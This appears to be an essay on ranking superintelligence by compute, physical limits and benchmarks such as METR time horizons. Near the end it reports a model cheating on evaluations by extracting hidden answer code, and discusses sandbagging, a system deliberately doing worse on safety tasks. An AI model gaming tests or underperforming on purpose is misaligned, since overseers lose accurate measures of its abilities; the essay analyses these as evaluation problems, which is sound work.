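Human emulation is the one program that would give Giant Computer a definite place in the ranking. If its owners had the emulation software and scans of people, the machine could do at least whatever those emulated people could do, alone or together, because it could run them. This is a lower limit, since better software might do far more with the same chips, but it is also the strongest claim about intelligence that computing power alone can support.

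Ranking a computer against human minds by computing power depends on how much computing power one emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if a model of each neuron's firing is enough. Their estimate rises to 10²² FLOP/s if the model must also follow the electrical state of every part of the cell, and to 10²⁵ FLOP/s if it must follow the cell's chemistry as well.

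| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per mind | Minds Giant Computer could run at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 8.2 trillion |
| Mouse-brain figure from Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up by number of neurons | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 70 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8.2 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | 820,000 |
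| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 820 |

If each emulation needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the machine could run one for every living person. It would lose its thousandfold advantage over the human race because an emulation would need 1,000 times Carlsmith's figure to do the same work. At 10²² FLOP/s per emulation, the machine couldn't quite run Million Copies, and at 10²⁵ it couldn't run Fast Emulation at full speed. A machine with "1,000 times the human race's computing power" could therefore host anywhere from about 800 emulations to 1,000 times the human population, depending on how much computing power each emulation needs.

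The newer estimates mostly support the upper rows. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, which scales the figure to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although human neurons also tend to have more connections. The scaled figure is about an eighth of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for the same kind of model. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that even a fairly simple electrical model of each cell contains unnecessary detail. But he also cites work from 2020 that used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and if every neuron took that much computation, a whole brain might need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

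Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ isn't really comparable with the others in the table. He estimated the computing power needed to match a brain's performance, which a design quite unlike a brain might achieve. An emulation has to reproduce a particular person, so it can't take the same shortcuts. His figure is a reasonable guess for a well-designed mind with human abilities, but it is probably too low for a copy of someone.

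Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of neurons' firing would need about 10,000 terabytes. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed the same amount to store all the connections in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program recomputed them at every step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 500 H100s that could do 10¹⁸ operations a second would hold 40 terabytes, or 1/250 of the estimate for one emulation.

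If Giant Computer consisted of H100s, it would therefore have room for about 33 million emulations rather than 8.2 billion. With its spare arithmetic capacity, it could in principle run each of them at 250 times human speed. By the measures in the previous section, these would be a very different competitor from 8.2 billion emulations running at human speed, and we can't tell from the machine's FLOP/s rating which of the two it could run.

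Leaving aside memory and the missing software, Fast Emulation at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per mind would need the arithmetic of about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the same speed per mind, Million Copies would need about 14 times the world's present stock. At 10²² FLOP/s per mind, even Fast Emulation would need 140 times that stock.

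### The physical limits

The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January would draw over 10 gigawatts, or nearly 700 watts each. Giant Computer would need about four trillion of them, which would use roughly 800 times as much electricity as the world generates, although physics allows much more efficient machines.

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A computer that ran on a brain's 20 watts and erased one bit per operation could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith notes that this falls to about 10²¹ if each operation erases eight bits, and to 10¹⁹ with the multiplying circuits in current chips. At the highest of these rates, Giant Computer could run on 23 megawatts, much less than a large data centre uses today. With current circuits working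 at Landauer's limit, it would need about 16 gigawatts.

Landauer's principle limits erasing, not computing as such. In theory, a machine could do arbitrarily long calculations while erasing very few bits. Bremermann's limit is harder to avoid, since it depends only on how much energy a piece of matter contains. The energy in a mass m is mc², and dividing it by Planck's constant h gives the highest possible rate:

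bits per second = mc² / h

For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰.

| Limit | Operations per second | Multiple of the human race's 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle, on the power all human brains use (164 gigawatts) | 6 × 10³¹ | 7 million |
| Landauer's principle, on the Sun's whole output | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Bremermann's limit, for one kilogram | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

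The last row generously counts each bit as one operation, but even at 1,000 bits per operation, a kilogram would exceed the human race by a factor of more than 10²². Engineers are unlikely to get near this limit. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar limit for a one-kilogram computer and found that the computer would run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

The size of a computer also limits how fast it can run a single mind. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, it has to cross Fast Emulation's hardware in 10 microseconds. Light travels only three kilometres in that time, so all the chips running that mind must fit within that distance. A machine spread over a continent could host billions of separate minds at human speed, but it couldn't run one mind a thousand times faster using all its chips. Very large computers are therefore better suited to Million Copies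 than to Fast Emulation.

Computing power could rise far above the human race's, but blind search would gain little from it. In a year, a kilogram of matter computing at Bremermann's limit and using one bit per text could write out every text of 40 characters. A machine with the computing power of all human brains could write out every text of 22 characters in the same time.

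## Measuring a superintelligence unlike any human

An examiner has to judge Novel Superintelligence by its results on tasks, because computing power is no basis for ranking it and, unlike an emulation, it has no original person to compare it with. The best-known scales for AI systems score such results against human performance, which works only while some person can still do the task.

### How long a task takes a person

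METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

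P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes people and β is how steeply the agent's success falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. With β set to 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Working faster or completing more tasks of the same length therefore does little to raise the horizon, and Fast Emulation would have much the same horizon as the expert.

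| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About one working week |

The Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on coverage of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal also reports that the horizon of the best models is doubling about every 3.6 months.

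A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30, so moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A longer time horizon is good evidence that one system is better than another at this kind of work, but the number of hours doesn't show how much better.

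### Beyond what anyone can time

We already lack good measurements of how long people take on the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it had then. The November update added much longer tasks.

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, starting from a 40-hour week in November 2026, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028 and a 40-year career in early 2030. Nobody can time an expert on a task that takes a whole career. METR could time a team instead, but a team of specialists can do things that one person couldn't do in any number of years, so the unit would change.

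The scale gives no value for a task that no person can do. An examiner might guess that the task would take people 300 years, but a guess of 3,000 years would make a system that completed it look ten times as capable.

People also fail more often at longer tasks, so one could instead look for the system's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to theirs. This length is very sensitive to how fast the system's lead shrinks. Suppose the system leads people by 2 units of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) on one-minute tasks. If the lead shrinks by 0.5 units each time the length doubles, it disappears after four doublings, at 16 minutes. If it shrinks by only 0.05, it disappears after 40 doublings, at about two million years. If it never shrinks, the system has no horizon of this kind. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a result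 of this sort, a horizon of about 844,000 years for a model that still failed at plenty of ordinary tasks.

METR may eventually stop using human hours as a measure. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, possible replacements include AI judges that estimate a task's difficulty, and many of the new measures would probably use other units.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

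Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. It uses the curve of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating AI progress.

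The formula for Epoch AI's index includes no human scores, and the index's zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and 150 on the current one because Epoch AI rescaled the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now have the highest scores.

Distances on the index depend on the assumed curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. They also depend on which benchmarks people write. New benchmarks usually test what current models can almost do, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect these choices. The index also cannot measure ability beyond the hardest questions that people can write and mark.

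In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed scales based on what a task demands instead of on the average score. They wrote 18 rubrics for these demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular subject, with levels that start at 0 and have no fixed top. A language model rates each question on every rubric. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its chance of success drops to 50%. If a system fails a chemistry question that demands level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge, its results on other questions would show whether it can usually meet each demand, and therefore which one probably caused the failure.

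The researchers tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks, and the profiles predicted well which new questions a model would answer correctly. For a mind with uneven abilities, a profile is more useful than a single number. But somebody will have to describe, in human terms, what makes a level 8 question harder than a level 7 one.

Those terms might not fit Novel Superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, general concepts because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. A machine without that bottleneck might form quite different concepts, or none of that kind. An examiner can look for signs of this in how a system's success changes with the rated demand. The scale suits the system if success falls steadily as demand rises. But if the system fails at level 2 and succeeds at level 5,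 the rubric is measuring something that affects people's performance but not the system's.

### A unit made from the gap between people

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, builds a unit out of the differences between people. It calls a system a superintelligence if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the system's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the professional scores M and the best human scores B, the system must score at least

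B + 2(B − M)

Suppose the best human chess player has a rating of 2,850 and the median professional 2,500. The gap is 350 points, and a superintelligence at chess needs to be twice that far above the champion, at 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. The champion would be favored over the professional by about 7.5 to one, and a system rated 3,550 would be favored over the champion by 56 to one, which is 7.5 squared. The best chess programs have ratings of around 3,650, so they would count as superintelligent at chess, although these ratings come from games between programs and are only loosely connected to human ratings.

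The result depends heavily on who counts as a professional. Many people who make a living from chess mainly teach, and their ratings are nearer 2,350. If they are the reference group, the gap is 500 points and the threshold rises to 3,850, which no program reaches.

Fast Emulation does surprisingly well when measured in this unit. By the chess programmers' rule of thumb, thinking 1,000 times as fast adds at most 500 to 700 points. A sped-up copy of the 2,500 player would reach 3,000 to 3,200, above the champion but below the first threshold. A sped-up copy of the champion would reach 3,350 to 3,550, which could just meet that threshold. So a mind might meet this definition at some tasks through speed alone.

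The unit also assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. Suppose the examiner replaces the chess games with 100 chess puzzles, of which the professional solves 70 and the champion 85. The formula then requires 115 correct answers out of 100, which is impossible. If the examiner first converts the scores to log-odds, the requirement is about 97, or 12 more than the champion solved.

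The unit becomes very small in fields where experts have little skill. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. If the best human leads the median professional by a hundredth of a point, a system needs to lead the best human by only two hundredths. In such a field, the threshold is either trivial to pass or, if the events are unpredictable, impossible for any mind to pass.

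The AI Futures Project's unit doesn't measure breadth. Genewein and colleagues consider a system that performs at the level of a human expert, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. Yet that unit would show it with no lead over the best human at any task.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

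An examiner who can't do a task may still be able to check the answer. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product is very hard. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing equivalent to one processor core running for about 2,700 years. By the standard formula for their method, a 300-digit number needs roughly 100 times as much computing and a 350-digit number roughly 6,000 times as much.

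Suppose the examiner gives each system 2,700 core-years and a series of longer and longer numbers to factor. A system that factors a 350-digit number must have found a much better method than the team's. The examiner can be sure of this without understanding the method or knowing any person who could do the same. Because the series has no end, the examiner can't run out of harder questions. The test therefore shows how far a system can go, while a single unsolved problem shows only whether the system can solve that problem.

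Other tasks have an open-ended score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a budget version of the speedrun together with information from Anthropic.

Forecasts can also be scored without a human answer key, because the outcomes eventually become known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecaster's probabilities. A score of 0 is perfect, and saying 50% every time gives 0.5. In the first year of a large forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The best also predicted events 300 days away as well as the others predicted events 100 days away.

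A Brier score doesn't show how much a forecaster could still improve. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and no further information exists, even an ideal forecaster will score 0.18 on average. An examiner who saw Novel Superintelligence score 0.18 on a set of questions couldn't tell whether it was an ideal forecaster of uncertain events or a mediocre forecaster of predictable ones. The examiner could still rank it against people who answered the same questions.

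### Contests between systems

A contest gets harder as the players improve, because the difficulty comes from the opponent. The program AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading Go professionals around the start of 2017. Later that year, its developer, DeepMind, played it against a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 games to 11. Both programs would presumably have beaten every professional every time, so games against people would not have shown which was stronger, but their games against each other clearly did.

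A rating from such contests may still hide weaknesses. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program rated far above any human. He used a strategy that another program had discovered by looking for flaws. The Go program was much better than Pelrine at Go as people normally play it, but it did not dominate him.

Go is also a single game, and most of what people want from a superintelligence isn't a contest. Having each system set problems for the other would make contests more general, but a weak system could multiply two large primes in secret and ask its rival for the factors. It would know the answer only because it started with the primes, and a far more intelligent rival might fail to find them. In a fair contest, both systems would have to work on problems that neither had prepared, which again raises the question of who chooses them.

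No general benchmark yet covers superhuman ability, and the definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use helps explain why. It requires a system to outperform groups of experts, but these groups are hypothetical, so they can't take the test. Many of the tasks people care about also have no answer that anyone could check quickly. Results on tasks that can be checked quickly are a poor guide to the rest, because the abilities of actual systems may be jagged, with some far above the human level and others below it.

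Universal intelligence avoids these problems in theory by covering every computable task, but Genewein and colleagues use it only as an informal guide. They consider limiting it to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. A strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, the ideal agent. A softer limit would give extra weight to the interesting tasks, but someone would have to identify them. Genewein and colleagues expect measuring and forecasting AI progress to become a substantial research field that needs a lot of resources.

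### Ways a score can mislead

A test saturates when a system gets nearly everything right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tasks that models had to do without first writing out their reasoning. Astra came so close to a perfect score that its 50% horizon could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra's was probably far longer than that, but the test could not measure how much longer. Cotra gives a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

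Mistakes in the answer key make saturation worse. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a mind that never errs will score 98%. With the steepness of the curve set to 1, the Epoch formula would put it 3.9 units above the benchmark. A weaker system would get the same rating if it shared the examiners' mistakes and got a different 2% of the questions wrong.

Some tests also have a best possible result. ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once leading AI systems understand how a game works, they generally finish levels about as efficiently as people do. If people need 30 actions on a level whose shortest solution takes 20, even a superintelligence can use at most a third fewer actions than they do.

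Uneven abilities are a different problem, since each score can be accurate and still give a false picture of the whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

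Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the Capabilities Index, on real work from its own office. Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI systems. From index scores, he estimates that in September the best model could do 26.7-hour benchmark tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 177 times his estimate of about nine minutes from Google's.

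Part of that gap may come from how the companies and METR define a task. METR times people who have never seen the project, while a company's own staff know it well and finish sooner. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside companies may have been impossible. But those differences would have to be enormous to explain a factor of more than 100. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A very long horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore weak evidence about judgement or general intelligence.

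A system can also score well by exploiting the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model repeatedly cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

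| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill, finding holes in the test. A more capable mind would probably find holes that the examiner never noticed, so a very high score needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of superintelligence.

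### When a system does less than it can

A system might also do worse work than it could, without saying so. Suppose it completes 20 of 100 coding tasks when an examiner says they are part of a safety project, but 35 of 100 equally hard tasks when the examiner describes them as ordinary product work.

The examiner would have concluded from the first set alone that the system could do 20% of such work. The second set shows that it can do at least 35%, and neither result rules out 50%. A genuine success proves that the system could do the task on that occasion, but a failure might simply mean that it didn't try, so a low score is only a lower bound on ability.

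If a system beats every person at a task, and not by luck, it is better than people at that task whether or not it was holding back. But if it loses, the examiner can't conclude that people are better, because the system may have been holding back. The same is true of contests, since a player can lose on purpose.

The examiner can compare Fast Emulation's score with the original expert's. If the expert had scored 145 on an IQ test and the emulation scored 100, it would be either a bad copy or unwilling to do its best. Novel Superintelligence has no original to compare it with, so the examiner can't tell whether a score is too low. The examiner could describe the same task in different ways and compare the results, but a system that held back by the same amount every time would just look less able.

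### Faster, or different in kind

Vinge thought that strong superhumanity would differ profoundly from mere speed. He illustrated this with a sped-up dog that never reaches a human insight. If Novel Superintelligence is to people as people are to dogs, Fast Emulation would never catch up with it. Scales that measure how much sooner or more often one mind succeeds would then leave out the most important difference between the two.

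In his 1998 mailing-list post, Bostrom raised a difficulty for this view. If the superintelligence is a computable process, as he thought it no doubt was, people with enough time and resources could in principle do everything it does by working through its program one step at a time.

The analogy with the dog fails in an important way here, because people can follow written rules for manipulating symbols, which a dog can't do at any speed. With enough paper, people can carry out any computation. They therefore have an ability that dogs lack and that no computable mind could exceed in the same way. The difference between people and Novel Superintelligence can't be that it takes some steps too advanced for a person to perform.

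The argument still leaves a huge practical gap in speed. Suppose the superintelligence performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for one brain, and a person with a pencil needs ten seconds for each operation. That person would need about 317 million years to work through one second of its thinking. The whole human race, working without sleep and dividing the steps perfectly, would need two weeks. Fast Emulation working alone would need 317,000 years of outside time.

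Bostrom accepted that the superintelligence's processing power might be so superior in practice that the "least misleading" description would be to call it qualitatively superior. He reasoned that a mind with that much power would quickly find better heuristics (rules of thumb for where to look) and better concepts, and would then need fewer steps for the next problem. Calculus similarly turned areas that took Archimedes great ingenuity to calculate into routine exercises for students.

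The step-by-step argument also assumes that people have the superintelligence's program. Fast Emulation starts without it, and finding it by trying possible programs would be another hopeless blind search. If somebody supplied the program, the emulation would do far better to run it on a computer than by hand, and the result would show what the program could do. A person doing the calculation by hand needn't understand the answer, or even know what problem it solves. So Bostrom's argument shows what people could produce with the right instructions, but it shows little about what they could think of by themselves.

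Understanding an answer is easier than finding one, and speed helps a lot with understanding. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 16 years of eight-hour days to read the 17 million lines of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fast Emulation, working the same hours, could finish in six days of outside time. But extra speed doesn't enlarge its memory, so it might still be unable to hold enough of the argument in mind to see why the proof works.

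An examiner could test how much of the gap is due to speed. Suppose Novel Superintelligence solves 100 new problems with checkable answers in a day. Fast Emulation then works on the same problems without seeing the solutions, and the examiner records at intervals how many it has solved. Two invented sets of results show how to interpret the test.

| Subjective time | Outside time | Solved, steady progress | Solved, progress levels off |
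|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.8 hours | 20 | 20 |
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 40 | 32 |
| 100 years | 5 weeks | 60 | 38 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 80 | 40 |

In the first set, each tenfold increase in time brings another 20 solutions. If that continued, the emulation would solve all 100 after 10,000 subjective years, or ten years of outside time. We could then reasonably say that the superintelligence was doing the same kind of thinking, enormously faster. In the second set, the last 900 years bring only two more solutions, so extra speed would hardly help.

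Levelling off could have other causes. The emulated expert might be bored or set in her ways after several centuries, which the examiner could check by giving her notes to a fresh copy of her. She might also lack a talent that another person has, so the examiner would need to repeat the test with emulations of many experts before drawing conclusions about human minds in general.

Even then, a count that stayed at 40 wouldn't prove that the other 60 problems were beyond human thought, because the next solution might take 10,000 subjective years or ten million. Vinge would call the gap a difference in kind, while Bostrom's argument allows it to be one of degree. But if the solution took ten million subjective years, anyone who needed it within a century would have to ask the superintelligence.
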